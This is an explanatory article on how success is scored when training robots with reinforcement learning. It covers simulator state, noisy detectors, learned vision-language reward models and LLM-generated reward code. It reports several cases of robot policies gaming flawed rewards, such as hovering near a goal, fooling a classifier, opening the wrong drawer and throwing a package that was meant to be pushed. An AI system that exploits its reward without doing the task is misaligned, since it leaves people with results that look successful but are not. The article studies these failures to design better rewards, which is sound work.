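A physics simulator gives robots most of the same advantages as a game. To draw a cube and work out how it moves, the simulator must store the cube's position, speed and orientation, and it calculates the forces wherever two objects touch. A success test can read these values directly. For ManiSkill's cube-picking task, the test amounts to one line, with distances in metres:

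success = (distance from cube to goal ≤ 0.025) and (arm is still)

A simulator stores the coordinates of a cube, so a program can test exactly whether a simulated robot arm has moved it to the right place. Thousands of simulated arms can run this test at every step. To start a new attempt, the program changes the cube's coordinates.

This exact information is called privileged state, because the simulator has it and a real robot doesn't. A designer can use it in training without making the finished policy depend on it. In the project with the multi-fingered hand, Yu and colleagues gave the policy only the inputs it would have on the real robot: 3D points from its cameras, readings from its own joints and a short history. The critic, the network that predicts the return, also received the simulator's exact state, which improved its predictions and sped up learning. The critic is used only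 during training, so nothing had to replace that information on the real robot.

An exact test can still score success wrongly if someone wrote the wrong condition. One reward measured the wrong face of a Lego brick, so it rewarded flipping the brick over. The check on the dish rack was also exact, but it counted attempts as successes when the plate never went in.

The simulator's physics can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an arm that reaches for a light bulb, in a simulator that leaves out a real barrier across the direct path. In simulation, reinforcement learning finds the direct path and the test correctly records a success, but the real arm would hit the barrier. Yu and colleagues compare the barrier to small details of a robot's shape that a simulator omits, which can cause collisions on the real robot.

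Simulators have no variable for some outcomes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, consider a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Even if the robot makes every movement correctly, the cup may still be dirty, so the task needs a separate test for cleanliness. Most physics simulators for robots don't model dirt. A designer could add it, with rules for how it sticks and how water removes it, but the test would then measure only how well the robot removes simulated dirt. The same applies to worn gears, a drained battery or a person startled by a fast-moving arm.

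Even the cube's position is no longer available when the policy runs on a real robot. Ibarz and colleagues note that robots, unlike agents in video games, aren't given a score, so cameras and other sensors have to supply the information that the simulator kept in memory.

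## Why is success hard to score on a real robot?

After a real robot arm puts a cup on a shelf, someone has to find out where the cup is, decide whether it counts as properly placed, and put it back on the table for the next attempt.

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, an early survey of the field (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013), calls the difficulty of defining a good reward the "curse of goal specification". One of its examples is a robot that plays table tennis. If the robot is rewarded only for winning matches, it may win so rarely that it never learns within the lifetime of its hardware. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, which create the usual loopholes. Suppose a robot has to bounce a ball on a racket, and part of its reward depends on how close the ball gets to a target height. Many policies would then lift the racket with the ball resting on it instead of bouncing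 the ball. The designer also has to measure the ball's height to use even this flawed reward.

### Estimating what a simulator would know

Cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors each capture part of a scene, with some noise and delay. As Gao and colleagues note, an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and the arm can block the camera's view as it reaches.

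Measurement noise causes the most scoring errors near the boundary between success and failure. ManiSkill's cube-picking task counts a cube as placed if it is within 2.5 cm of the goal. Suppose a camera on a real arm measures that distance with a typical error of 1 cm (one standard deviation). A cube 3 cm from the goal should fail, but about 31% of readings will put it inside the limit. If the program takes ten readings with independent errors, the chance of at least one false success is more than 97%. An arm rewarded this way could learn to hover just outside the goal until a reading falls within the limit by chance.

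Requiring five readings in a row to agree cuts the chance of a false success to 0.3% for any given set of five. But this works only if the errors are independent. If someone bumps the camera and every reading comes out 1 cm too small, five readings are no better than one. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) raises the same concern about detectors that signal when a robot should move on to its next instruction. Random errors in 10% of checks did no harm in its tests, but a real detector that misses a success may keep missing it for a long time.

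*MT-Opt* (2021), a project in which seven robot arms learned to lift and place objects, used three cameras for scoring because people often couldn't tell from one image whether an attempt had succeeded. Lighting causes trouble too. Ibarz and colleagues, who ran robots around the clock, found that the ceiling lights had been switching off for part of the night, leaving very dark images.

### Outcomes that no sensor measures

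Some failures would be hard to see even with better cameras. A cup may have a hairline crack after a hard landing, and a table may look clean but still have a thin film of grease. The designer can measure something related, such as the force of the landing or the number of wipes, but the robot then learns to improve that measurement rather than the result the designer wants.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to drape a cloth smoothly over a box. When its reward was based on the distance from the gripper to a goal position, the gripper moved there in a straight line, and no straight path can drape the cloth. The robot could measure its gripper's position well, but that position revealed little about the cloth.

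In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tried to score a robot's attempts to fold a sock in half. A program that judged the sock's shape and area accepted about 20% of the failures and rejected about 20% of the successes. The team then trained an image classifier on 200 human demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts by the robot. The classifier was still wrong about 15% of the time. Sometimes the sock had folded twice, into a Z, which is hard to see without a depth camera. Other folds were hard even for people to label.

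More labels would not make people agree on what counts as a good fold, because they have no shared rules like those chess players accept before a game. Suppose one person accepts a folded sock with edges up to 2 cm out of line and another allows only 1 cm. If a tenth of the robot's folds fall between these limits, a detector that matches one person's judgement perfectly is wrong about 10% of folds by the other's standard. The designer can settle the disagreement by setting a limit of 1 cm, but a program then has to locate the edges of a soft sock to within a few millimetres. A shirt would need many such limits, for the collar, sleeves and creases.

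### Adding sensors for one task at a time

Ibarz and colleagues mostly avoided these difficulties by finding a measurement suited to each task. In one project, which taught an arm to open a door, a motion sensor measured the angles of the door and its handle. In another, a motion capture system, which tracks a body with cameras around the room, measured how fast a four-legged robot walked. Robots learning to grasp checked how far their fingers had closed and compared images of the scene with and without the object.

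| Task | What the reward measures | What it misses | Why it doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | angles of the door and handle | scratches, strain on the hinges, a knock against the frame | each new door needs a sensor, and few tasks have one angle that shows success |
| Walking | speed of the body | wear on the motors, damage to the floor | it works only where the cameras can see the robot |
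| Grasping from a bin | whether the fingers closed on something, and whether the scene changed | which object the robot took, whether it damaged the object, some small objects | it depends on holding something and then dropping it in view |

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) explains that the grasping check has two parts because finger position can miss small or thin objects. For the second part, the arm moves out of view while a camera photographs the bin. The robot then drops whatever it is holding into the bin, and the camera takes another picture. If the two pictures differ, the robot had picked something up.

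*QT-Opt* (2018) used this comparison as its reward and reached a grasp success rate of 96%, so the comparison was accurate enough to learn from. Of 28 attempts it had recorded as failures, 3 were actually successes. This count can't be used to estimate how many recorded successes were false.

A success check that works for one gripper may not work for another. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a competition robot that picked up parts with three tools and needed a separate check for each. For the suction tool, the robot measured air pressure, which drops when a part seals the cup. For the general-purpose gripper, it measured the gap between the fingers. The precision gripper was too flexible for that measurement to be reliable, so the robot held the gripper in front of a red table tennis racket and judged from the average colour whether it was holding a part.

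*DISF* (2025) also relies on the gap between the fingers, because its team couldn't measure an object's position and orientation as accurately on the real robot as in simulation. After lifting the object, the gripper tries to close again, and the grasp counts as a success if the fingers stay more than 3 mm apart. This test would count a firm grasp on a very thin object, such as a playing card, as a failure.

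A robot needs the added sensors only while it learns. A policy trained from camera images on a laboratory door with sensors could open ordinary doors without them, much as a policy trained in simulation can do without privileged state. But without sensors, the robot can't keep learning from the ordinary doors. Singh considers the need for new instruments for every task a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory.

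Software that locates objects in images could replace some of the sensors, but Ibarz and colleagues point out that this partly defeats the purpose of learning from images. Engineers train policies on raw images largely to avoid building such software by hand.

Researchers can also change the task to suit the detector. Mirchandani and colleagues first chose a shorter, stiffer sock and a table surface with more friction. When scoring was still unreliable, they had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook instead. They could score this almost without error by checking the colour of the image at the hook and requiring the gripper to be open for five steps. Robots in published experiments therefore often do tasks that are easy to score, so the results may be a poor guide to how well robots would learn tasks that are harder to score, such as folding laundry.

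### When half the rewarded trials are failures

A detector with a low error rate can still give mostly wrong rewards early in training, when nearly every trial is a failure. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 1,000 trials, and its detector is right 95% of the time for successes and failures alike. On average, the detector rewards 47.5 of the 50 successes and 47.5 of the 950 failures, so half of the rewarded trials are failures. If the robot succeeds less often than this, failures make up more than half.

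In general, if p is the robot's success rate, f is the share of failures that the detector accepts, and m is the share of successes that it misses, then

share of rewarded trials that are failures = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

The table gives this share for detectors that are equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Robot's success rate | Detector right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
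|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 6% | 1% | 0.3% |

The sock-folding robot succeeded about 30% of the time. If a detector had misjudged 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, about 37% of the folds it accepted would have been failures.

Robots that are still learning normally have low success rates. In *MT-Opt*'s test data, attempts to lift a particular kind of object succeeded between 2% and 14% of the time. After people had labelled about 5,000 images per task, its detectors misclassified only 0% to 1% of the failures as successes. But because failures were so common, about 13% of the rewarded attempts to lift a bottle would still have been failures.

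A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a trained detector that judged 468 of 500 trajectories correctly, or 93.6%. It wrongly accepted 24 of the 224 failures and wrongly rejected 8 of the 276 successes. Because more than half of the trajectories were successes, only 8% of the trajectories it accepted were failures. If the robot had succeeded 5% of the time, with the same detector error rates, 68% of the accepted trajectories would have been failures.

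The damage depends on whether the errors are random. With the 95% detector and random errors, a policy's average reward is 0.05 + 0.9 × its success rate. A policy that succeeds more often still gets a higher average reward, so the best policy stays the same, but learning takes longer. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 5% of the time takes nearly twice as many trials as it would with a perfect detector. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about five times as many.

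Real detectors tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose all the false successes occur because the camera can't distinguish a cup on the shelf from a cup held just in front of it. Holding the cup in front of the shelf then earns the reward every time, while placing it on the shelf earns the reward only 95% of the time. Holding the cup there is therefore the best policy, and it is probably easier to learn.

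Some methods keep only the rewarded trials and train the robot to imitate them. If the detector's errors were random and the robot imitated these trials perfectly, success would rise from 5% to 50% after one round and to 95% after two. With the camera that can't judge depth, success would also reach 50% after one round, but it would then stop improving because the remaining failures would all be fakes that the detector accepts.

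Robots do learn behavior that earns reward without completing the task. In one of Singh's examples, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and a trained classifier supplied the reward. The robot learned an odd arm movement that the classifier scored as certain success, although the object was not on the marker.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the effect on a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. They took the reward from *Robometer* (2026), a trained model that scores camera images. It often gave high scores for opening the upper drawer. Training in simulation with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's success signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within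 the margin of error.

They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained on the model's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, and those trained on the simulator's signal did so in 10.0%. The success rate rose with both rewards, so the problem would not have been visible from that measure alone.

False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested artificial rewards containing each kind of error and found that false positives lowered the final score more. This favours a strict detector. *VLAW* (2026), for example, counts a trial as a success only if its model gives success a probability above 0.8.

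In the 5% example, suppose a stricter detector missed half of all successes but accepted only 0.5% of failures. The share of rewarded trials that were actually failures would fall from half to about 16%. But the robot would also get about half as many true rewards, at a stage when they are already rare. A stricter detector would also still make the mistakes it is confident about.

### Time, wear and resets

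A robot takes far longer than a game program to make the same number of attempts. The robot arms in *MT-Opt* took about 25 seconds per attempt, including the reset, and made nearly 800,000 attempts in 16 months, with a pause during the COVID-19 pandemic. AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about ten minutes. Kober and colleagues point out that nobody can speed up a task on a real robot. This makes designing a reward by trial and error slow. If each version takes four hours of robot time to test, ten versions take a working week.

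The robot also wears down as it works. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on one robot's fingers reduced the performance of their best grasping policy by 5% within 800 grasps. At 25 seconds each, 800 grasps take less than six hours. If a designer tested a policy trained with one reward in the morning and a policy trained with another in the afternoon, they could blame the second reward for a drop in performance caused by worn fingers. Alternating between the two policies during the test spreads the wear over both.

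Objects can also change. Mirchandani and colleagues ran one oven-mitt policy for 600 attempts without retraining it, and its success rate fell considerably over the day. The rate recovered after the mitt sat unused for several hours, so they suspect that repeated handling had slightly deformed the fabric.

After every attempt, someone has to restore the scene. In one project that Ibarz and colleagues describe, a person kept returning a hockey puck to the robot. In another, people moved a walking robot back to its start each time it reached the end of a five-metre area. Both projects stopped after fewer than 1,000 trials, when the people doing the resets began to get back pain.

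*MT-Opt* automated resets with two bins joined by a motorised hinge, which shuffled the objects and tipped them back for the next attempt. But automatic resets sometimes fail. In Mirchandani's project, the oven mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until the team attached a string so the robot could pull it back. Each *MT-Opt* arm made about 3,300 attempts a day, so a 1% failure rate would require a person to step in about 33 times a day for each robot.

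For some tasks, resetting the scene between trials is as hard as the task itself. A robot that practises screwing a cap onto a bottle also has to unscrew it, and a robot that practises cutting food needs new food each time. The reset also needs its own success detector, because the program has to check whether the cup is back on the table or has rolled onto the floor before the next trial starts.

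### Moving the training into simulation

Much robot learning avoids these problems by training in simulation, where the success test is exact and resets take no effort. The finished policy uses only the robot's own sensors, so nobody has to calculate a reward on the real robot. People still have to judge whether the policy works, but a hundred or so trials may be enough, and a person can score those by eye.

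This has worked well for walking. The designer can write the reward in terms of speed, height and contact forces, which are all available in the simulator. A walking robot mostly touches only the ground, with a few fairly rigid feet, so much of the uncertainty is about the robot itself, which engineers can measure.

Ibarz and colleagues found that their simulations of legged robots were inaccurate mainly because they modelled the motors poorly and left out delays. After the team modelled both more accurately, gaits learned in simulation worked on the real robot without real-world training data. Designers can account for much of the remaining uncertainty by varying mass, friction and delays during training, as Seo's team did with its humanoids.

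The evidence in 2013 did not point clearly to this success. Kober and colleagues reported that policies transferred well when the task was self-stabilising, such as when an elastic string kept pulling the ball back to the racket. Policies often transferred poorly for unstable tasks such as balancing a pole, where small errors grow quickly. Walking on two legs is also unstable. Faster simulators probably explain much of the later success, because they let a policy practise on thousands of slightly different simulated robots, so it learns to correct errors instead of relying on one exact model.

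Kober and colleagues also warned that contact and friction are hard to model, which still makes it difficult for robots to handle objects. When an arm screws in a light bulb, success depends on how its fingers grip the glass and how the thread fits. The next object has a different shape and surface. Cloth and dough are even harder to handle because they can bend and stretch in many ways.

Results from 2026 show that robots can now learn some tasks involving contact in simulation. The policy for screwing in a light bulb with a multi-fingered hand was trained in simulation and did well on the real robot, but only when its team kept it close to human demonstrations.

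Luo and colleagues' drawer policies succeeded about a third less often on the real arm than in simulation. Those trained on the simulator's exact signal succeeded in about 31% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. The researchers wanted to compare rewards, not achieve the best possible transfer, and their policies were weak even in simulation, so the gap doesn't show how well training in simulation can work at its best.

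Some practice on the real robot can make up for an imperfect simulator. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy that was trained only in simulation and succeeded in 70% of real attempts. Training on 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%, a level that had previously taken more than 500,000. But those 5,000 grasps still needed a success detector that worked on the real robot.

To simulate an open-ended household task such as tidying a kitchen, someone would have to model the mess in many different kitchens and write a test for "tidy", in addition to making the physics more accurate. People would disagree about whether a simulated kitchen is tidy as much as they would about a real one.

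Another option is to learn the simulator itself from recordings of the real robot, which could in principle cover materials that nobody can model accurately by hand. *GroundedDream* improves policies inside a learned model of this kind, which predicts what will happen. But the predictions don't include the exact success signal that an ordinary simulator provides, so a trained detector again has to judge success. For each of four real tasks, the team recorded 80 attempts and used 50 to train the detector, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Even a perfect score on 15 attempts would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 18%.

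## How much of the expert's work can models now do?

Models can now do part of two jobs that used to need an expert, judging success from images and writing the reward function as code. Judging from images matters on a real robot that has no sensor suited to its task. The reward code usually reads exact positions and contact forces, so it generally needs a simulator to supply them.

### A judge for one task

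HIL-SERL, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2024, trains a separate neural network for each task to classify whether camera images show success. To provide the training data, an operator steers the robot arm through the task several times and labels the images, typically about 200 that show success and 1,000 that don't. During reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the network detects success and 0 otherwise.

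The recorded failures have to include near misses. If the robot must push a memory module into its slot on a circuit board, for example, the operator also records the module halfway in and just beside the slot. If the robot still finds a position that fools the classifier, the operator can record that position as a failure and retrain the classifier. The operator also takes over the arm when it gets stuck, and the policy learns from these corrections.

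With this method, real robots learned precise assembly tasks in about one to two and a half hours and succeeded almost every time. Labelling the images takes only minutes, but each new task needs its own classifier. A person still has to notice when the robot earns reward without succeeding.

### Judges for many tasks

A general reward model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and scores the attempt without any new labels. Three such models appeared in early 2026, all built on vision-language models.

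Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model that learns from them sees few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful videos by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot gets only partial credit if the new instruction is to put it on a shelf. Other models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. Together with attempts that people had scored, this produced 45,072 training examples. The RoboReward model gives a whole attempt one score, from 1 for no progress to 5 for a perfect result.

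*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary vision-language model with no extra training. The method shows the model the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. This avoids asking the model for a percentage, which many models are bad at giving.

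For 150 successful attempts, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction (a probability of about 19% for "True") and −5.04 with an instruction from another task (about 0.6%). "True" is rarely the model's most likely answer, even when the robot succeeds, but the gap in reward between right and wrong instructions is large enough to be useful.

Robometer learned from more than a million trajectories, including failures. For successful demonstrations, *Robometer* assumes that progress rises evenly with time, so the middle frame counts as 50%. That rule doesn't work for failures, because nobody knows how much progress the robot made. The model therefore also learns to pick which of two videos follows an instruction better, and a failed attempt can serve as the worse video without a progress score. Some training videos run partly backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost.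 At each frame, Robometer estimates progress and the probability that the task is complete.

The comparisons made a large difference. On videos from new scenes, a version trained only on progress ranked attempts with a correlation of 0.31 to people's judgements, where 1 means the same order. Adding comparisons to the training data raised this to 0.54, and then adding failures raised it to 0.64.

### How accurate are the general models?

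Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 279 robot episodes, 150 of them successes. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Score on 279 episodes |
|---|---|
| TOPReward, with a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.965 |
| TOPReward, with an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.939 |
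| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 0.930 |

Pairing each successful episode with each failed one gives 19,350 pairs. TOPReward's best version scores the failure above the success in about 680 of them, and Robometer does so in about 1,350. For this test, TOPReward's score combined the rise in the probability of "True" relative to "False" over the video with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole attempt.

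Even when a model ranks a robot's attempts well, someone still has to choose the score above which an attempt counts as a success. Early in training, real successes can be so rare that even a few false positives outnumber them.

The Robometer team's test of the two methods gave a very different result. For ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, *Robometer* reported a correlation of 0.64 for its own model and 0.13 for TOPReward with the 8-billion-parameter model. This test used different videos and a different measure. The format of the question may also have mattered, because Chen and colleagues found that using the usual chat format can make TOPReward much less accurate. Until an outside group tests both methods on the same videos, neither team's ranking is a safe guide to which one to use.

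RoboReward's benchmark uses a simpler measure, the average gap between the predicted score and the true one on the five-point scale. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts, with a person checking every score. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had the smallest average error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, had an error of 0.906.

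Errors varied widely around these averages. RoboReward's error was 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. Its training also helped less on natural failures than on constructed ones. Training reduced the underlying model's error from 0.892 to 0.665 across the whole benchmark, but only from 0.847 to 0.768 on 1,000 attempts that people had originally scored. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because the team used it to check the constructed labels before a person saw them.

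### Progress scores and yes-or-no scores

Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues tested which kind of score a model should learn to predict, using three simulated tasks where they knew the true result of every attempt. They trained one version of a vision-language model to predict success or failure, another to predict progress on a continuous scale, and a third to predict progress on a five-point scale. Each version then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning by scoring each attempt once, at the end.

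Policies learned much faster from either progress score than from the learned yes-or-no score. The five-step score worked about as well as the continuous one and is easier for people to label consistently, so the team chose it for RoboReward.

The simulator's exact yes-or-no signal did slightly better than both learned progress scores, so the result does not mean that yes-or-no rewards are a poor choice in general. Progress scores seem to help by making the model's mistakes smaller. If a model mistakes a near miss for a success, a yes-or-no reward is wrong by its full range, while a score of 5 instead of 4 is wrong by only a quarter of the range.

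Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward to train a real robot arm that already had a weak general-purpose policy. For comparison, they trained the arm with a person's yes-or-no labels and with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
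| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so on the towel task RoboReward led to 10 successes and the person to 15. RoboReward clearly supplied a usable reward, but the trials are too few to show how much better a person is.

Gemini's errors were easy for people to spot. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel, much like the cup held in front of the shelf. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly but described the usual ending, in which the gripper grasps the handle and pulls, instead of what happened.

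### Full marks for the wrong object

The Robometer team tested both models on a different real arm, starting from a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, success reached 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

*Robometer* attributes the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score for an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. The same score determined when an attempt was over, so the mistake also ended the attempt before the robot could pick up the right object. RoboReward made this mistake even though its training data included many videos paired with instructions that didn't match them.

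A competing team ran the test, using the smaller version of RoboReward, whose error on its own benchmark is 0.845, compared with 0.665 for the larger version. Robometer has a similar weakness, as Luo's team found with the drawers.

Chen and colleagues measured this weakness by scoring videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, then scaling each video's scores to add up to 1. The correct instruction received an average share of 0.42 with TOPReward and 0.15 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 for an even split. Both models respond to the instruction, but on average neither gives the correct one more than half of the total.

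### Why a good score on recorded videos may not last

A test on recorded videos measures a reward model's accuracy on the behaviour in those videos. Reinforcement learning then shifts behaviour towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10 of 1,000 recorded failures, and all 10 show the toy hanging above the towel. Its false-positive rate is only 1%. But the robot learns from the reward to hang the toy there. Once 60% of the robot's failures are of this kind, the same model accepts at least 60% of them, because the videos it judges have changed.

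Some evidence suggests that accuracy on recorded videos still matters. Lee and colleagues trained policies on the three simulated tasks using several versions of one reward model, from barely trained to fully trained. The versions that were more accurate on recorded videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. In *Robometer*'s simulated tests, the versions that ranked videos better also trained policies faster. Both studies compared versions of the same kind of model, so they don't show that accuracy predicts which of two different methods will train a better robot.

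In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where it did not. They compared Robometer's reward, a plain success reward and their own reward by training a two-armed robot with each, starting from the same kind of pretrained policy. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Plain success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
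| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, Robometer's detailed feedback did much worse than a reward for success alone. It was already behind after 30 and 60 attempts, so one unlucky evaluation doesn't explain the gap.

RARM uses one video of the task done correctly. A small network compares the robot's last few frames with every part of that video and finds the closest match. The robot gets a reward of 1 only when the match is convincing and further along in the video than any previous match. Otherwise it gets 0, so it can't collect reward by waiting in a promising position.

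RARM's requirement for a convincing match seems to matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues compared one successful cloth fold with one failed fold, giving a reward of 1 each time a model's estimate of progress reached a new high. The failed fold received 88% as much reward as the successful one with Robometer's estimates, and 50% as much with RARM's. Without the match requirement, RARM's estimates gave the failed fold 189% as much.

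RARM's advantage depends on having a demonstration of the exact task, while Robometer needs only an instruction. RARM's creators also ran the comparison themselves. RARM can misjudge how far along a task is when the task repeats the same movement, such as stirring, because the same image appears at several points in the video.

All three projects trained their real robots much as Yu's team trained the multi-fingered hand. They learned which noise to feed into a fixed policy, so the robots stayed close to familiar movements. That probably limits how far a robot can exploit a flawed reward, so a policy free to learn any movement could be a harder test for these models.

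### Writing reward code

A fast simulator needs thousands of rewards computed in parallel, which is slow with a large reward model. A few lines of code that read the simulator's state take much less computation, and a person can inspect them. Ma, Liang and colleagues showed in *Eureka* (2023) that a language model could write and improve such code.

Eureka automates the trial-and-error loop that human designers use. It gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions. It trained a policy on each one and kept the reward whose policy did best on the task metric. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each reward term had changed during training and wrote 16 revised versions. The search ran for five rounds, or 80 training runs. The resulting rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks.

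That comparison used the human rewards that came with the benchmarks, and Eureka chose its own rewards using the same task metric that decided the comparison. The result therefore shows that an automatic search with many training runs can find a reward that beats a fixed one, but not that GPT-4 was better than an expert with the same number of runs.

Eureka's summaries contain only numbers. The distance to the goal shrinks in much the same way whether a humanoid throws a box to its destination or pushes it there, but a person watching the video would see the difference immediately.

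Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added video to the loop. Their system uses GPT-5 and works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the simulator code, then divides the task into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four candidate rewards for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task, with terms for the subtasks.
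3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from each attempt and the value of each reward term. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
5. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then revises the reward to fix the main failure.

The search runs for five rounds. Lee and colleagues tested it on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. They compared it with Eureka, also run with GPT-5, and with the dense rewards that came with the benchmarks. Success means passing the benchmark's own test. For the second measure, GPT-4.1 watched videos and rated how well the robot followed the instruction. The table shows these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

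| Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human dense reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, tabletop | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Following instructions, tabletop | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Success, humanoid | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions, humanoid | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Most of the improvement came from reviewing the video, which raised the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83 on the charger and package tasks. Dividing each task into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but barely changed the rating.

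The number of candidates mattered too. With one per round instead of eight, success on the same two tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Much of the system's strength therefore comes from trying many rewards and discarding the bad ones.

### The thrown package

One humanoid task shows what the video review adds. The instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal, but the success test checked only whether the package ended up close enough to the goal.

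The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to its destination. It passed the success test in 95% of attempts, but GPT-4.1 rated it only 0.29 for following the instruction. Because Eureka's feedback contained no images, it didn't show whether the humanoid had thrown or pushed the package.

The Reward Design Agent also began with a poor solution. Its humanoid leaned its upper body against the package and pushed without using both hands properly. This passed the success test too, but GPT-5 reviewed it and found the hand contact weak and uneven. It reworded the subtask to require both palms on the package, then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores.

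The same kind of multiplication stopped ManiSkill's arm from earning reward for nudging its cube along the table. Suppose the left hand scores 0.9 for contact and the right hand 0.1. Multiplying the reward for moving the package by their average, 0.5, would let a humanoid pushing with one hand keep half of it, while multiplying by the lower score leaves only a tenth. By the end of the search, the humanoid still passed the success test every time, and its instruction rating had risen from 0.30 to 0.67.

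A human designer could have written this fix in a few minutes after watching the video. The system's achievement was detecting the problem and choosing a sensible fix without anyone watching.

### Do models now beat experts?

The averages suggest that generated rewards outperform human ones, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. On success, the Reward Design Agent beat the human reward on eight of the 16 tasks, tied on seven and lost on one. Nearly all of its lead on the tabletop tasks came from inserting a peg, rolling a ball and plugging in a charger. It lost on stacking cubes, where the benchmark's staged reward reached 0.99 and the generated reward reached 0.67.

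The human rewards were benchmark defaults. Lee and colleagues trained every policy with the same algorithm and settings, but only the generated rewards went through rounds of revision with that algorithm. Human experts normally revise their rewards too, but they had no chance to do so here. Booth's team found that rewards can be overfit to one training setup, so some of the generated rewards' advantage may disappear with another algorithm.

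The measure of following instructions also puts the human rewards at a disadvantage, because the humanoid benchmark had no written instructions until Lee and colleagues wrote them for their study. The people who designed the package reward never saw the instruction to maintain contact. But that reward also failed at its intended task, since its policies never delivered the package.

The rating is doubtful for two reasons. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 so that GPT-5 would not grade its own work, but another vision-language model may make the same mistakes. The Reward Design Agent also has an advantage when a model does the grading, because it chooses rewards by how good the videos look to a model, while Eureka relies on numbers.

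On the basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave the agent's policies a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction, although they never passed the success test. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball had discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. Without that task, the agent's average rating on humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which is still above Eureka's 0.46. Human ratings would be more convincing evidence of the agent's lead.

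People also supplied the hardest part of the specification by writing the instructions, the simulator and the success test. The model could read the test's code while it wrote the reward. In the package example, if the test had measured whether the humanoid kept both hands on the package, Eureka's search would have rejected the throw without any video.

In a fairer comparison, experts would get the same instruction, algorithm and number of training runs as the model, and people would judge the results without knowing whether an expert or a model wrote each reward. It should also use current models. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so models can probably do more now than these results show.

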